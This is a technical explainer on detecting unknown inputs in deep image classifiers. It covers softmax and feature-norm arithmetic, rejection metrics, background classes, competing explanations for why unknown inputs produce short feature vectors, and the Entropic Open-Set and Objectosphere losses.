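# Training losses that penalise feature magnitude to detect unknown inputs in deep classifiers

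## Background: how a classifier meets an input it was not trained on

A deep classifier is a neural network that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Its last step turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one over that list, so it assigns every input to a listed class, even when the correct class is not on the list. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a digit classifier that receives a letter and returns one of the ten digits. Even a long list omits many classes. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, 2022) notes that the ImageNet challenge, a standard benchmark of photographs, has 1,000 classes, while WordNet, the hierarchy of English concepts on which it is based, has more than 100,000.

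One family of remedies changes the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The new loss is lower when the network gives inputs from the known classes a long internal vector and other inputs a short one. The best-known example is the Objectosphere loss of 2018. Length matters because of the arithmetic of the network's final layer.

### From an input to a set of probabilities

Write x for the input and K for the number of classes. All layers except the last map x to a feature vector F(x), which is simply a list of numbers. It has two entries in the small network that Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, use for plotting, and 1,024 in their larger one. The last layer holds one weight vector W_c for each class c and computes a raw score, the logit, as a dot product:

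l_c(x) = W_c · F(x)

The softmax function then converts the K logits into K positive numbers that sum to one:

S_c(x) = exp(l_c(x)) / [exp(l_1(x)) + … + exp(l_K(x))]

The network outputs the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest softmax score. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy, which for a sample of class c is −log S_c(x). It is close to zero when the correct class gets nearly all the probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

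A dot product equals the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The logit therefore has three factors, a form that van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, use to explain what training does to feature length:

l_c(x) = ‖W_c‖ · ‖F(x)‖ · cos α_c

Here α_c is the angle between F(x) and W_c. The weight norm ‖W_c‖ belongs to the class and is the same for every input. The cosine depends only on the direction of the feature vector. The feature norm ‖F(x)‖ depends on the input and is common to all K logits, so doubling it doubles every logit at once. The ranking of the classes stays as it was, but the probabilities move, as the ratio of any two softmax scores makes plain:

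S_a(x) / S_b(x) = exp( ‖F(x)‖ · [‖W_a‖ cos α_a − ‖W_b‖ cos α_b] )

If the direction of F(x) stays fixed, the term in square brackets is constant. As the norm goes to zero, the exponent goes to zero, every ratio goes to one, and the probability of every class goes to 1/K. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) proves that multiplying all logits by a factor above one keeps the top class and never lowers its probability. *Cosine Normalization* (2017) gives an example in which logits of 1 and 2 produce probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, while logits of 10 and 20 produce practically 0 and 1. Scaling the logits down to 0.1 and 0.2 produces 0.475 and 0.525.

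One can also ask how long the vector has to be before the network becomes confident. Van den Bergh and colleagues derive a sufficient condition. The score S_c(x) exceeds 1 − ε whenever

‖F(x)‖ > [log((1−ε)/ε) + log(K−1)] / [‖W_c‖ cos α_c − the largest ‖W_b‖ cos α_b among the other classes]

In a classifier with ten classes and weight vectors of length one, suppose the feature vector has a cosine of 0.9 with the winning class and 0.4 with the runner-up. A feature norm above about (2.94 + 2.20) / 0.5 = 10.3 is then enough to give the winning class a probability of 0.95. Dropping the term log(K−1), which is 2.20 here, shows that the winning class cannot reach 0.95 with a norm below about 5.9, whatever the cosines of the other eight classes. A network trained to give high probabilities therefore has to produce feature vectors of at least a certain length.

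Many linear layers add a constant b_c, called a bias, to each logit. At F(x) = 0 the logits then equal the biases, so the softmax is flat only if all the biases are equal. Dhamija and colleagues therefore state their theorems for layers without biases. Feature length and softmax confidence are related, but a flat softmax does not imply a short feature vector. A long vector at right angles to every W_c has logits of zero and also gives equal probabilities. A long vector midway between two classes can give each a probability of about a half.

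### Known, negative and unknown samples

A study of rejection has to distinguish three kinds of sample, and the digit experiment of Dhamija and colleagues includes all three. The known classes are the ten handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, which the network learns to classify. The negative samples are handwritten Latin letters, which are included in training only so that the network learns not to classify them as digits. The unknown samples are characters of Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, which appear only in testing.

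Many papers call negatives "known unknowns" or "background", but Palechor and colleagues found "known unknown" more confusing than helpful and used "negative" instead. A new image of a letter at test time is still a negative, because its class is not new. Rejecting it is much easier than rejecting Devanagari. Dhamija and colleagues' formal notation groups both in one set of "unknown test samples", so readers should check which of the two a reported rejection rate refers to.

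These distinctions also depend on an input's label rather than its appearance. A handwritten "l" can look identical to a "1", and a "g" or a "q" can look identical to a "9". Van den Bergh and colleagues built a test around these pairs.

### Open set recognition and out-of-distribution detection

Two research fields, open set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, work on this problem. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines open set recognition as accurately classifying samples of known classes while detecting samples of all other classes. OOD detection determines whether an input comes from the training distribution. The survey also requires that OOD detection not harm classification, and treats the two fields as solving the same problem for ordinary classifiers. In practice, they differ in their test data and metrics.

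*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) describes how the two fields differ in their test data. Papers on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection take unknown images from other datasets. For example, a network learns the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and the test adds house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Open-set papers take unknown images from other classes, for instance by training on four CIFAR-10 classes and testing on classes from the related dataset CIFAR-100. Switching datasets usually changes the framing, texture and image processing as well as the class, and a detector may pick up on those other changes. Researchers call a change of classes semantic shift and a change of appearance within the same classes covariate shift. A drawing of a dog is a covariate shift for a network trained on photographs of dogs, and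 most users would still want the answer "dog".

OOD papers also class their test sets as near or far, depending on how closely they resemble the training data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) follows the common grouping for networks trained on ImageNet, in which SSB-Hard and NINCO count as near because their classes resemble ImageNet's, and iNaturalist (plants and animals) and Textures count as far. Bisgin and colleagues remark that OOD detectors usually do well on far data and typically fail when known and unknown classes are similar.

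Another difference, according to Yang and colleagues, is that open set recognition discourages extra training data by design, because its researchers want a provable bound on open-space risk, roughly the danger of accepting inputs far from anything in the training set. On that strict reading, a loss that needs negative samples is not an open-set method. Dhamija and colleagues still use the term "open set" for their losses, as do the groups that later tested those losses on ImageNet.

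### How to measure rejection

Almost every detector works by a score and a threshold θ. If the score of the top class is at least θ, the system outputs that class; otherwise it outputs "unknown". Two rates describe the result. The correct classification rate (CCR) is the share of known samples that pass the threshold with the right class on top. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unknown samples that pass with any class at all:

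CCR(θ) = (known samples with the correct class on top and a score ≥ θ) / (all known samples)

FPR(θ) = (unknown samples with a top score ≥ θ) / (all unknown samples)

Suppose five known samples score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, and the one at 0.80 has the wrong class on top. Five unknown samples score 0.85, 0.60, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20. At θ = 0.65 four known samples pass, but only three of them correctly, so the CCR is 3/5 = 0.6. One unknown sample passes, so the FPR is 1/5 = 0.2. Lowering the threshold step by step gives the rest:

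| Threshold θ | CCR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Plotting CCR against FPR over all thresholds gives the Open-Set Classification Rate (OSCR) curve, which Dhamija and colleagues adapted from face recognition. At the curve's right-hand end, where nothing is rejected, CCR equals the ordinary accuracy on known classes, here 0.8. CCR is computed only from known samples and FPR only from unknown ones, so adding ten times as many unknowns of the same kind does not shift the curve. Rescaling the scores without changing their order, such as by squaring softmax scores, also leaves it unchanged, so the curve can be used to compare softmax scores with raw logits.

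The left-hand end of the curve matters most in applications, since few users can tolerate many false positives, so papers tend to plot the FPR axis on a logarithmic scale. The size of the test set limits how far left the curve goes. With 4,500 unknown images, the smallest FPR above zero is about 0.0002, and Dhamija and colleagues give no CCR at 0.0001 for a test set of that size. The curve can also end early because of saturation: if many unknown samples have a softmax score of 1 to within numerical precision, no threshold separates them from the most confident known samples. Bisgin and colleagues objected to summarising the curve by the area under it because the curves of different methods stop at different points. Van den Bergh and colleagues, who include several members of that group, still relied on the area two years later.

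OOD papers mostly report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a random known sample scores higher than a random unknown one. The example has 25 such pairs, and the known sample scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.84. The misclassified sample at 0.80 accounts for four of those 21 pairs. If the network had classified it correctly, the AUROC would still be 0.84, but the CCR at θ = 0.65 would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. Bisgin and colleagues "vigorously discourage" the AUROC for open-set work for this reason. That seems too strong if the only goal is to separate known from unknown samples, but a high AUROC alone does not show whether the accepted samples are classified correctly.

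Another OOD metric is the FPR at a 95% true positive rate, which counts every accepted known sample as a true positive, even if the classifier mislabels it. In the example, the threshold must be 0.40 or lower to accept at least 95% of the known samples, which gives an FPR of at least 0.4. Open-set papers often report results from their curves at far stricter FPRs of 0.01 or 0.001.

### Two older remedies

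A simple way to detect unknown inputs is to reject any input whose largest softmax score falls below a threshold. This relies on the network spreading probability over all classes when an input is unfamiliar, which ordinary training does not enforce. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a modest lead on weak evidence can still produce high confidence. In the digit experiment, most Devanagari characters received a high score for some digit. Dhamija and colleagues measured a correct classification rate (CCR) of 0.90 at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1, but only 0.08 at an FPR of 0.01. Rejecting 99% of the Devanagari characters would therefore have meant rejecting more than nine-tenths of the digits as well.

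Ofer Matan and colleagues noticed the weakness in 1990, in work on handwritten characters. They added a constant exp(α) to the denominator of the softmax, so the scores of the known classes no longer have to add up to one. When all logits are well below α, the constant dominates the denominator and every class score is small. The constant acts as an extra "none of the above" output whose logit is fixed at α.

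A background class, also called a garbage class or K+1 class, makes that extra output trainable. The network has K + 1 outputs instead of K, all negative samples are labelled K + 1, and training uses ordinary cross-entropy. Object detectors have long used a background class because most of the image regions they propose contain no object of interest. Negatives tend to outnumber the samples of any single known class, so Palechor and colleagues weight each class in inverse proportion to its size. At test time they take the score only from the K known classes. A large background probability still lowers this score because it leaves less probability for the known classes.

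In the digit experiment, the background class raised the CCR at an FPR of 0.01 from 0.08 to 0.75. Dhamija and colleagues still criticised the method because it requires the features of all inputs from outside the known classes to gather in one region, even if some resemble a known class, and because it assumes that the negatives represent all the unknown inputs the network will later meet. A test by Bisgin and colleagues illustrates the second problem. It used 30 breeds of hunting dog as known classes, 31 other hunting breeds as negatives and 55 classes of other four-legged animals as unknowns. Compared with a plain softmax network, the background class raised the CCR at an FPR of 0.1 from 0.34 to 0.47 when the inputs to be rejected were new images of the negative breeds. When they were the unknown animals, the CCR fell from 0.44 to 0.40, so what the network had learned about rejecting the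 negative breeds did not carry over to other animals.

The evidence on the background class has since become more mixed. In ImageNet experiments by van den Bergh and colleagues, it did better than the losses that manipulate feature length, particularly when combined with a test-time score sensitive to the feature norm. It is now a baseline that any new loss using negative samples has to beat.

A background class and a length-penalising loss both change the network's weights during training, and so change the feature vectors it produces. A post-hoc method, such as a softmax threshold or the OpenMax method of 2016, leaves the weights unchanged and computes a new score from the network's features, logits or probabilities. According to Krumpl and colleagues, post-hoc methods are practical because they need no retraining or samples from outside the known classes, and do not reduce accuracy on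 those classes. But they are limited by the features the network has already learned. If a digit and a Devanagari character end up at the same point in feature space, any score computed from that point will be the same for both.

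## Checking the premise: when unknown inputs produce small features

Networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy often give unknown inputs shorter feature vectors than known ones, as Dhamija and colleagues observed in 2018. Losses such as the Objectosphere loss increase this difference. The difference depends on the dataset, the architecture and the layer, and researchers disagree about its cause. If a network lacks it, a norm penalty has to create it from the negative samples alone, so the difference is worth measuring before training with such a loss.

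### How the gap opens during training

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tracked the gap in feature norm between known and unknown classes during training. They trained a small convolutional network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and kept the other four as unknowns. The network had 128-dimensional features and no bias in its final layer. At the start of training, test images from both groups had similar feature norms. During training, the average norm grew much more for the known classes than for the unknown ones. The class weight vectors also grew, despite weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

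The loss function explains part of this. Write the feature vector as a length r times a direction u, and let a_j = W_j · u be the logit that class j would get at length one. For a sample of class c, the cross-entropy and its derivative with respect to length are

L(r) = −r a_c + log[exp(r a_1) + … + exp(r a_K)]

dL/dr = (S_1 a_1 + … + S_K a_K) − a_c

The sum in brackets is the average of the a_j, weighted by the softmax scores. If the correct class has the largest a_j, then a_c is above that average and a longer vector lowers the loss. If a wrong class has the largest a_j, a longer vector eventually raises the loss. For two classes with a-values of 0.9 and 0.4, the loss at length zero is 0.69 whichever class is correct. At length 10 it is 0.007 if the correct class has the 0.9 and 5.007 if it has the 0.4. Cross-entropy therefore favours long vectors for samples the network classifies correctly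 and short ones for samples it gets wrong.

Unknown inputs play no part in training, so none of this concerns them directly. Vaze and colleagues assume that the network will respond to images of new classes much as it responds to hard-to-classify images of known classes. That seems plausible, but it does not follow from the derivative.

They also compared three scores on the same network: the largest softmax score, the largest logit and the feature norm alone. The logit gave a higher AUROC than the softmax score, and the norm alone did "remarkably well". They attribute the difference to softmax cancelling the magnitude of the features. "Cancelling" is a little too strong, since feature length still affects the probabilities, but softmax compresses differences between confident predictions. For example, doubling logits of 10 and 5 raises the largest probability only from 0.993 to 0.99995.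 The gain from using logits depends on the data. With an improved training recipe, switching from softmax to logits raised the AUROC from 0.901 to 0.936 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.827 to 0.830 on TinyImageNet, where the network was trained on 20 classes and tested with 180 unknown ones.

### Missing familiar features

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) bases its explanation on the unknown image rather than the loss. Each entry of the feature vector acts as a detector for some visual pattern, such as a wheel or a patch of fur. An object of a new class contains fewer of the patterns that help to identify the known classes, so fewer detectors respond, the feature vector has a smaller norm and the logits are lower. On this view, the network responds weakly because familiar patterns are missing, and it has no detectors for the new patterns that are present.

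In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, an image of a known class activated about ten features above a level of 1, while an image of one of the four held-out classes activated about six.

Dietterich and Guyer ran a second experiment to check that the missing features belong to the object and not to its background. They used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs in which annotators have outlined each object. They trained a network on eight classes, including dogs and trains, and kept seven others, including cats and buses, as unknowns. They then heavily blurred each known object, left the background sharp, and recorded which features changed. A feature that weakened must have responded at least partly to the object. If it also had a positive weight for the class, it counted as a familiar feature in the sense of the hypothesis.

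The unknown image with the lowest maximum logit scored below an average known image, and these familiar features accounted for 6.2 units of the difference. Features that indicate the absence of a pattern and count against the class added 1.1, and all other features added less than 0.2 in total. Across all 857 unknown images, the familiar object features explained nearly all of the variation in the maximum logit. Because these measurements concern the maximum logit, they are relevant to the feature norm only through the counts of active features.

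The mechanism fails for some images in the same data. For the unknown images with the highest logits, the shortfall was negative, meaning those objects activated the familiar features more strongly than an average known object did. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which a network confidently confuses a new class with a similar known one. Dietterich and Guyer expect the same failure when a photograph contains a known object next to an unknown one. Conversely, when they blurred the known objects in the test images, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54 because the known images then lacked familiar features too.

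If the hypothesis is right, a network with a richer set of feature detectors should reject unknown inputs better. Dietterich and Guyer took ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and another ten as unknown. They trained one network on the known classes only and another on those plus the 80 remaining classes, each with its own label. With scores computed from the ten known classes alone, the AUROC was 0.757 for the first network and 0.886 for the second. Training on the extra classes gave the second network more specialised features, and images of unknown classes still activated fewer of them. This differs from training on negative samples, because the network learned to name the extra classes rather than reject them.

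In convolutional networks, unknown inputs may produce small features because they match fewer of the network's kernels. A kernel is a small learned pattern that a layer compares, by a dot product, with every patch of its input. Patches that match the kernel give high outputs. These outputs form a grid called a feature map, which has a small norm when few patches match. If kernel matching is the cause, the signal need not be strongest at the end of the network. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2023) found, in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that the norm at a block other than the last can be the better indicator. To choose the block without any unknown data, they generate artificial outliers from the training images and pick the block with the largest ratio of real to artificial image norms. They also note that unrecognisable patterns and adversarial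 images, which an attacker has altered to mislead the network, can activate the kernels without containing any known object.

### The norm as the confidence of a hidden classifier

Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the explanation given by Vaze and colleagues is not general. They trained a network with weight decay in which feature norms shrank overall during training, and unknown inputs still ended up with clearly shorter vectors than known ones. Growth in feature norms therefore cannot be the cause in every case. This objection does not apply to the other half of the explanation, that cross-entropy favours shorter vectors for misclassified samples than for correctly classified ones.

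The paper's own explanation uses a simplified copy of the classifier, in which every positive weight connecting the feature vector to the logits becomes +1 and every other weight becomes −1. A class's score is then the sum of the features weighted +1 minus the sum of the features weighted −1. No feature is negative, because the layer ends in a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. For example, if the feature vector is (3, 0, 2, 0), a class with weights (+1, −1, +1, −1) scores 3 − 0 + 2 − 0 = 5, and a class with weights (+1, +1, −1, −1) scores 3 + 0 − 2 − 0 = 1.

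No sign pattern can score more than 5, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, which mathematicians call the ℓ1 norm. A class reaches this maximum when its +1 weights fall on exactly the active features. Park, Chai and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining gap:

0 ≤ ‖F(x)‖₁ − (score of class k) ≤ (largest absolute entry of F(x)) · ‖sign(F(x)) − b_k‖₁

Here b_k is the sign pattern of class k, and sign(F(x)) is +1 for active features and −1 for the others. Training tends to align the two patterns. In a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the gap shrank along with the mismatch in signs. When the patterns align, the norm approximates the largest logit of the hidden classifier, so an input with low hidden confidence has a short feature vector.

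The proof's weak point is the step from "low confidence" to "unknown". It assumes that the hidden classifier is sufficiently unsure about unknown inputs, based on earlier theory that holds under regularity conditions. But overconfidence on unknown inputs is the problem all these methods are meant to address. Park, Chai and colleagues accept that the norm may share the weaknesses of other scores based on a classifier's output.

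There is also a mismatch with the losses, which penalise the Euclidean norm ‖F‖₂ rather than the L1 norm ‖F‖₁. For a vector of d entries, the two norms satisfy ‖F‖₂ ≤ ‖F‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖F‖₂. With 2,048 entries, √d is about 45, so one norm can separate two groups of images much better than the other.

An experiment with altered labels supports the claim that the norm measures discrimination in general, not knowledge of particular classes. Park, Chai and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the real labels, with random binary labels, with a separate label for every image, and with one label for all images. The norm distinguished outside images from the training images in every case except when all images had the same label. This separation extended to CIFAR-10 test images only when the images that shared a label were related, as they are with real labels or when each image shares its label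 with altered copies of itself. Good separation on training images can therefore reflect memorisation.

### Sensitivity to the input

Another account uses the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of derivatives of the feature vector with respect to the input. Training draws images of one class together in feature space, so the features should change little as the input varies within a class. It also pushes different classes apart, so the features have to change quickly somewhere between classes, and unknown inputs may well lie there. The norm of the Jacobian should then be small at known inputs and larger at unknown ones.

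This claim about sensitivity does not by itself explain short feature vectors. In a ReLU network without biases, F(x) = J(x) x, so a larger Jacobian allows a longer feature vector. The account may explain why known and unknown inputs separate, but a norm penalty works only if their feature vectors differ in length.

In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured a related kind of sensitivity, how sharply the loss curves as the network's weights change. For a CIFAR-10 network, the largest curvature was about 203 on known data, 1,228 on near OOD data and 3,417 on far OOD data. This is consistent with unknown inputs lying in unstable regions, although curvature in the weights differs from the Jacobian with respect to the input. Feature length also affects curvature, at least in feature space. A long feature vector pushes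 the softmax outputs towards 0 and 1, where the loss is nearly flat, so the longer features of known inputs could explain part of the flatness around them.

### Where the explanations differ

Apart from the Jacobian account, these explanations are mostly compatible and may describe the same events at different levels, but they can be tested in different ways. If the growth account of Vaze and colleagues is right, known images that the network misclassifies should also have short features. If familiarity is the cause, covering part of a known object should shorten its features, and the gap in length between known and unknown inputs should narrow as the unknown classes resemble the known ones more closely. Kernel matching implies that an earlier layer may separate known from unknown inputs better than the last layer does. The hidden-classifier account implies that the feature norm should fail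 on the same inputs as other confidence measures.

Near unknowns matter most to someone building a detector. The explanations based on familiarity, kernel matching and the hidden classifier all imply that an unknown object made of familiar parts will get a long feature vector, and ordinary training gives no reason to expect a short one.

Dietterich and Guyer's prediction that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance has held up less well. The Mahalanobis distance is a post-hoc score that measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class mean, relative to the usual spread of the features in each direction. They expected the maximum logit to do better because it uses the features that matter to each class, while the Mahalanobis distance uses all of them. In their tests it did much better, with an AUROC of 0.883 against 0.597 on CIFAR-10. However, the Mahalanobis distance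 is among the best detectors on some large networks trained on ImageNet, and its failures on others are related to feature norms.

### Exceptions by architecture, layer and dataset

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined 44 ImageNet models. They argue that the evidence for smaller norms on unknown inputs comes mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time, and that the pattern does not hold in general. They took detailed measurements on three transformers, which are networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. In SwinV2-B, the feature norms vary strongly both between and within known classes, with many extreme values. DeiT3-B16 has similarly extreme values. In a ViT-B16 trained with a particular mix of augmentation and regularisation (augreg), the norms stay close to what a Gaussian model would produce.

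Accuracy does not predict this difference. SwinV2-B classifies 87.1% of ImageNet test images correctly, and the augreg model classifies 84.5% correctly. But when both use the Mahalanobis score with a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, SwinV2-B accepts 58.2% of the unknown images in NINCO, while the augreg model accepts 31.3%.

In SwinV2-B, known and unknown images with short feature vectors both get a small Mahalanobis distance, so the detector accepts them. Many unknown images have fairly short vectors, which makes them harder to detect in this model. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the features of unknown images and got worse when they shortened them. To fix this, they divide every feature vector by its length before estimating the class means and the shared spread. This brought the spread of individual classes closer to the shared estimate in SwinV2-B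 and DeiT3-B16, and left it unchanged in the augreg model. It also lowered false positive rates consistently across the 44 models.

A short feature vector counts as evidence of an unknown input under one score and of a known input under another, so the score has to match the norm penalty used in training. When known classes differ widely in their typical norm, no single norm threshold suits all of them.

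The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of network. Park, Chai and colleagues report the plain ℓ1 norm's average AUROC over several OOD datasets in different settings. A projection head is a small network that some training methods add on top of the main one.

| Training data | Network | Layer measured | AUROC of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | average pooling | 0.93 |
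| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 with projection head | hidden layer of the head | 0.92 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | average pooling | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 with projection head | hidden layer of the head | 0.58 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 with projection head | hidden layer of the head | 0.64 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so the norm was a poor detector in the last two settings. The rows differ in both architecture and layer, so it is hard to separate their effects. Park, Chai and colleagues suggest that the plain norm misses half of the signal because it reflects which features a known image activates but not which ones it switches off. Dividing the norm by the number of active features raised the AUROC of the ResNet-50 with a projection head from 0.58 to 0.92. They added a head to the ViT because its usual output comes from a LayerNorm, which rescales each vector and can erase differences in length.

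The dataset matters too. Park, Jung and colleagues took networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy and recomputed several post-hoc scores after dividing each feature vector by its length. The table gives the AUROC. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. ReAct caps unusually large activations before scoring, and FOLD is their own score, based on the curvature of the loss in feature space.

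| Score | CIFAR-10, length kept | CIFAR-10, length removed | ImageNet-200, length kept | ImageNet-200, length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax score | 0.898 | 0.920 | 0.874 | 0.877 |
| ReAct | 0.893 | 0.921 | 0.881 | 0.623 |
| FOLD | 0.897 | 0.925 | 0.878 | 0.622 |

On CIFAR-10, removing the norm improved every score. On ImageNet-200, two of the three fell sharply. The energy score (the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits) also fell, from 0.875 to 0.649. Park, Jung and colleagues conclude that full normalisation discards informative differences in length on the more varied dataset. They recommend dividing by ‖F(x)‖^α instead, with α near 1 for CIFAR and near 0.2 for ImageNet.

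The softmax row is a reason for some caution about that conclusion. Features of length one give small logits, and when all logits are close to zero, the energy score is roughly log K plus their average, which contains little information about the top class. The largest softmax score still ranks inputs by how far the top logit exceeds the average. Part of the collapse may therefore come from the form of the scores rather than from losing the norm.

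The CIFAR-10 columns also seem at odds with Vaze and colleagues' finding that the norm alone works well there. The two studies used different networks and unknown images, but the results need not conflict, because length and direction can hold overlapping information. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) describes a model that estimates how typical a feature vector is. The model was trained only on vectors scaled to length one, yet its estimates still correlated with the original norms. Where direction already separates known from unknown inputs, removing the length makes detection only slightly worse, even if length would have been a good score by itself.

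### The check to run

Before adding a penalty, one can test the premise by comparing feature-norm histograms for known and held-out classes. This involves setting aside several classes, preferably including some that resemble the remaining ones, and training the intended architecture on the rest with plain cross-entropy and the final system's weight decay and pretraining. Pretraining must not include the held-out classes. Vaze and colleagues avoided ImageNet weights in their tests on birds, cars and aircraft because ImageNet contains some of the same classes.

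The next step is to compute ‖F(x)‖ at the layer to be penalised, which is normally the one that feeds the final linear layer. If that layer ends in a LayerNorm, the norm may barely vary, so the penalty may have little effect. The norm should be the same one the loss will use, and it should be computed on test images, since the experiment with random labels showed how misleading training images can be. Far OOD data should have a separate histogram, because mixing them with the held-out classes could make the separation look better than it is for near unknowns.

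Drawing a separate histogram of the norms for each known class also helps. Suppose the norms of class A centre on 20, those of class B on 10 and those of the held-out images on 12, each with a standard deviation of 1. Nearly every image of A has a larger norm than the held-out images, but an image of B does only about 8% of the time. With equal numbers of A and B, the AUROC of the norm is about 0.54, which suggests no signal, although the norm separates A from the held-out images almost perfectly and usually ranks B below them. A penalty that sets one minimum norm for all known samples would have to change the features of B far more than those of A.

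If the held-out classes have clearly smaller feature magnitudes than every known class, the premise holds for that network, and the penalty strengthens an existing difference. If only the far data have smaller magnitudes, rejecting near unknowns will depend on what the network learns from the negative samples. If the histograms coincide, rejecting any unknown input will depend on those samples, and it is sensible to test a background class or a post-hoc score that uses direction for comparison before committing to a norm penalty.

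## The Entropic Open-Set and Objectosphere losses, step by step

Ordinary training can give unknown inputs shorter feature vectors than known ones as a by-product. Dhamija and colleagues made this difference a goal of training, in two stages. Their Entropic Open-Set loss (EOS) is lowest for a negative sample when the network gives every known class the same probability. Their Objectosphere loss adds a penalty on the length of the feature vector. Neither loss needs an extra output for negatives.

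A negative can therefore point in the same direction as a known class as long as its feature vector is short, whereas a background class requires negatives to gather in a region of their own. For example, a letter that shares strokes with a digit can activate the same features more weakly. Dhamija and colleagues also hoped that the network would have more capacity for the known classes without having to learn features specific to the negatives.

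### The entropic term

With K known classes and softmax scores S_1(x) to S_K(x), the EOS loss is

known sample of class c: J_E(x) = −log S_c(x)

negative sample: J_E(x) = −(1/K) · [log S_1(x) + … + log S_K(x)]

The loss for known samples is ordinary cross-entropy. The loss for negatives is also a cross-entropy, but with a target of 1/K for each of the K classes. *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss* (Vareto, Linghu and colleagues, 2023) writes it in this form. The reasoning is that nothing is known about which class a negative relates to, so the target should be the distribution with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, from zero when one class has all of it to log K when every class has 1/K.

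The negative term is smallest when all softmax scores are equal, and the proof takes two steps. An average of logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean, and the geometric mean of positive numbers never exceeds their ordinary mean. The K scores sum to one, so their ordinary mean is 1/K, and

J_E(x) = −log(geometric mean of the scores) ≥ −log(1/K) = log K

The two means are equal only when all the numbers are equal, so the loss equals log K only if every score is 1/K. Dhamija and colleagues give a longer proof of the same lemma. They suppose that some scores lie above 1/K and others below, expand the logarithms as Taylor series, and show that any such deviation raises the loss.

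Researchers in OOD detection developed nearly the same loss, called outlier exposure (OE), which trains on an auxiliary set of real outliers. Van den Bergh and colleagues consider the two losses essentially equivalent, except for the weight given to negatives. OE averages the loss separately over known samples and outliers, then multiplies the outlier average by a fixed weight, 0.5 for images. If an EOS implementation averages over the whole batch, the weight depends on the batch's ratio of known samples to negatives. With two known samples per negative, the result equals OE up to a constant factor. With equal numbers, the negatives count twice as much as in OE.

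### From equal probabilities to short features

Softmax scores are equal exactly when the logits are equal. If the final layer has no biases, the logits are l_c = W_c · F, so a feature vector of zero makes every logit zero and the loss reaches its minimum of log K. Dhamija and colleagues state this as their first theorem.

The theorem describes the end point but not why training should move towards it. For that, write the feature vector as a length r times a fixed direction u, as in the analysis of cross-entropy above, with a_j = W_j · u. For a negative sample,

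J_E(r) = log[exp(r a_1) + … + exp(r a_K)] − r · (a_1 + … + a_K)/K

dJ_E/dr = (S_1 a_1 + … + S_K a_K) − (a_1 + … + a_K)/K

The derivative is a weighted average of the a_j minus their plain average. The softmax gives larger a_j more weight, so for any r above zero the derivative is positive unless all the a_j are equal. Shortening the feature vector of a negative therefore lowers its loss in nearly every direction, even though the EOS formula contains no norm. For a known sample, by contrast, the sign of the derivative depends on whether the classifier is right.

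The exception is a direction in which all the a_j are equal. Dhamija and colleagues point out that F = 0 need not be the only minimum, because the feature space may contain vectors at right angles to every W_c. A vector that has the same non-zero dot product with every W_c also gives equal logits, so F only has to be at right angles to the differences W_a − W_b. K weight vectors have at most K − 1 independent differences, so in a feature space of d dimensions, at least d − K + 1 dimensions leave the softmax flat. The larger network in the 2018 paper has 1,024 features and ten classes, so it has at least 1,015 such dimensions. The small plotting network has two features and ten classes, so it has none unless the endpoints of all ten weight vectors lie on one line. Zero is therefore normally its only minimum, even without a norm penalty.

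A long vector in a flat direction gives equal probabilities, but a small change in direction can make them unequal. If a vector of length 100 turns by three degrees, its tip moves by about 5.2, which can be enough to make one logit dominate. An input that resembles a negative without matching it could therefore still get a confident prediction. At length 1, the same turn moves the tip by only about 0.05. Dhamija and colleagues added the norm penalty to get a more stable solution.

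### The norm penalty

The Objectosphere loss is

known sample: J_R(x) = J_E(x) + λ · max(ξ − ‖F(x)‖, 0)²

negative sample: J_R(x) = J_E(x) + λ · ‖F(x)‖²

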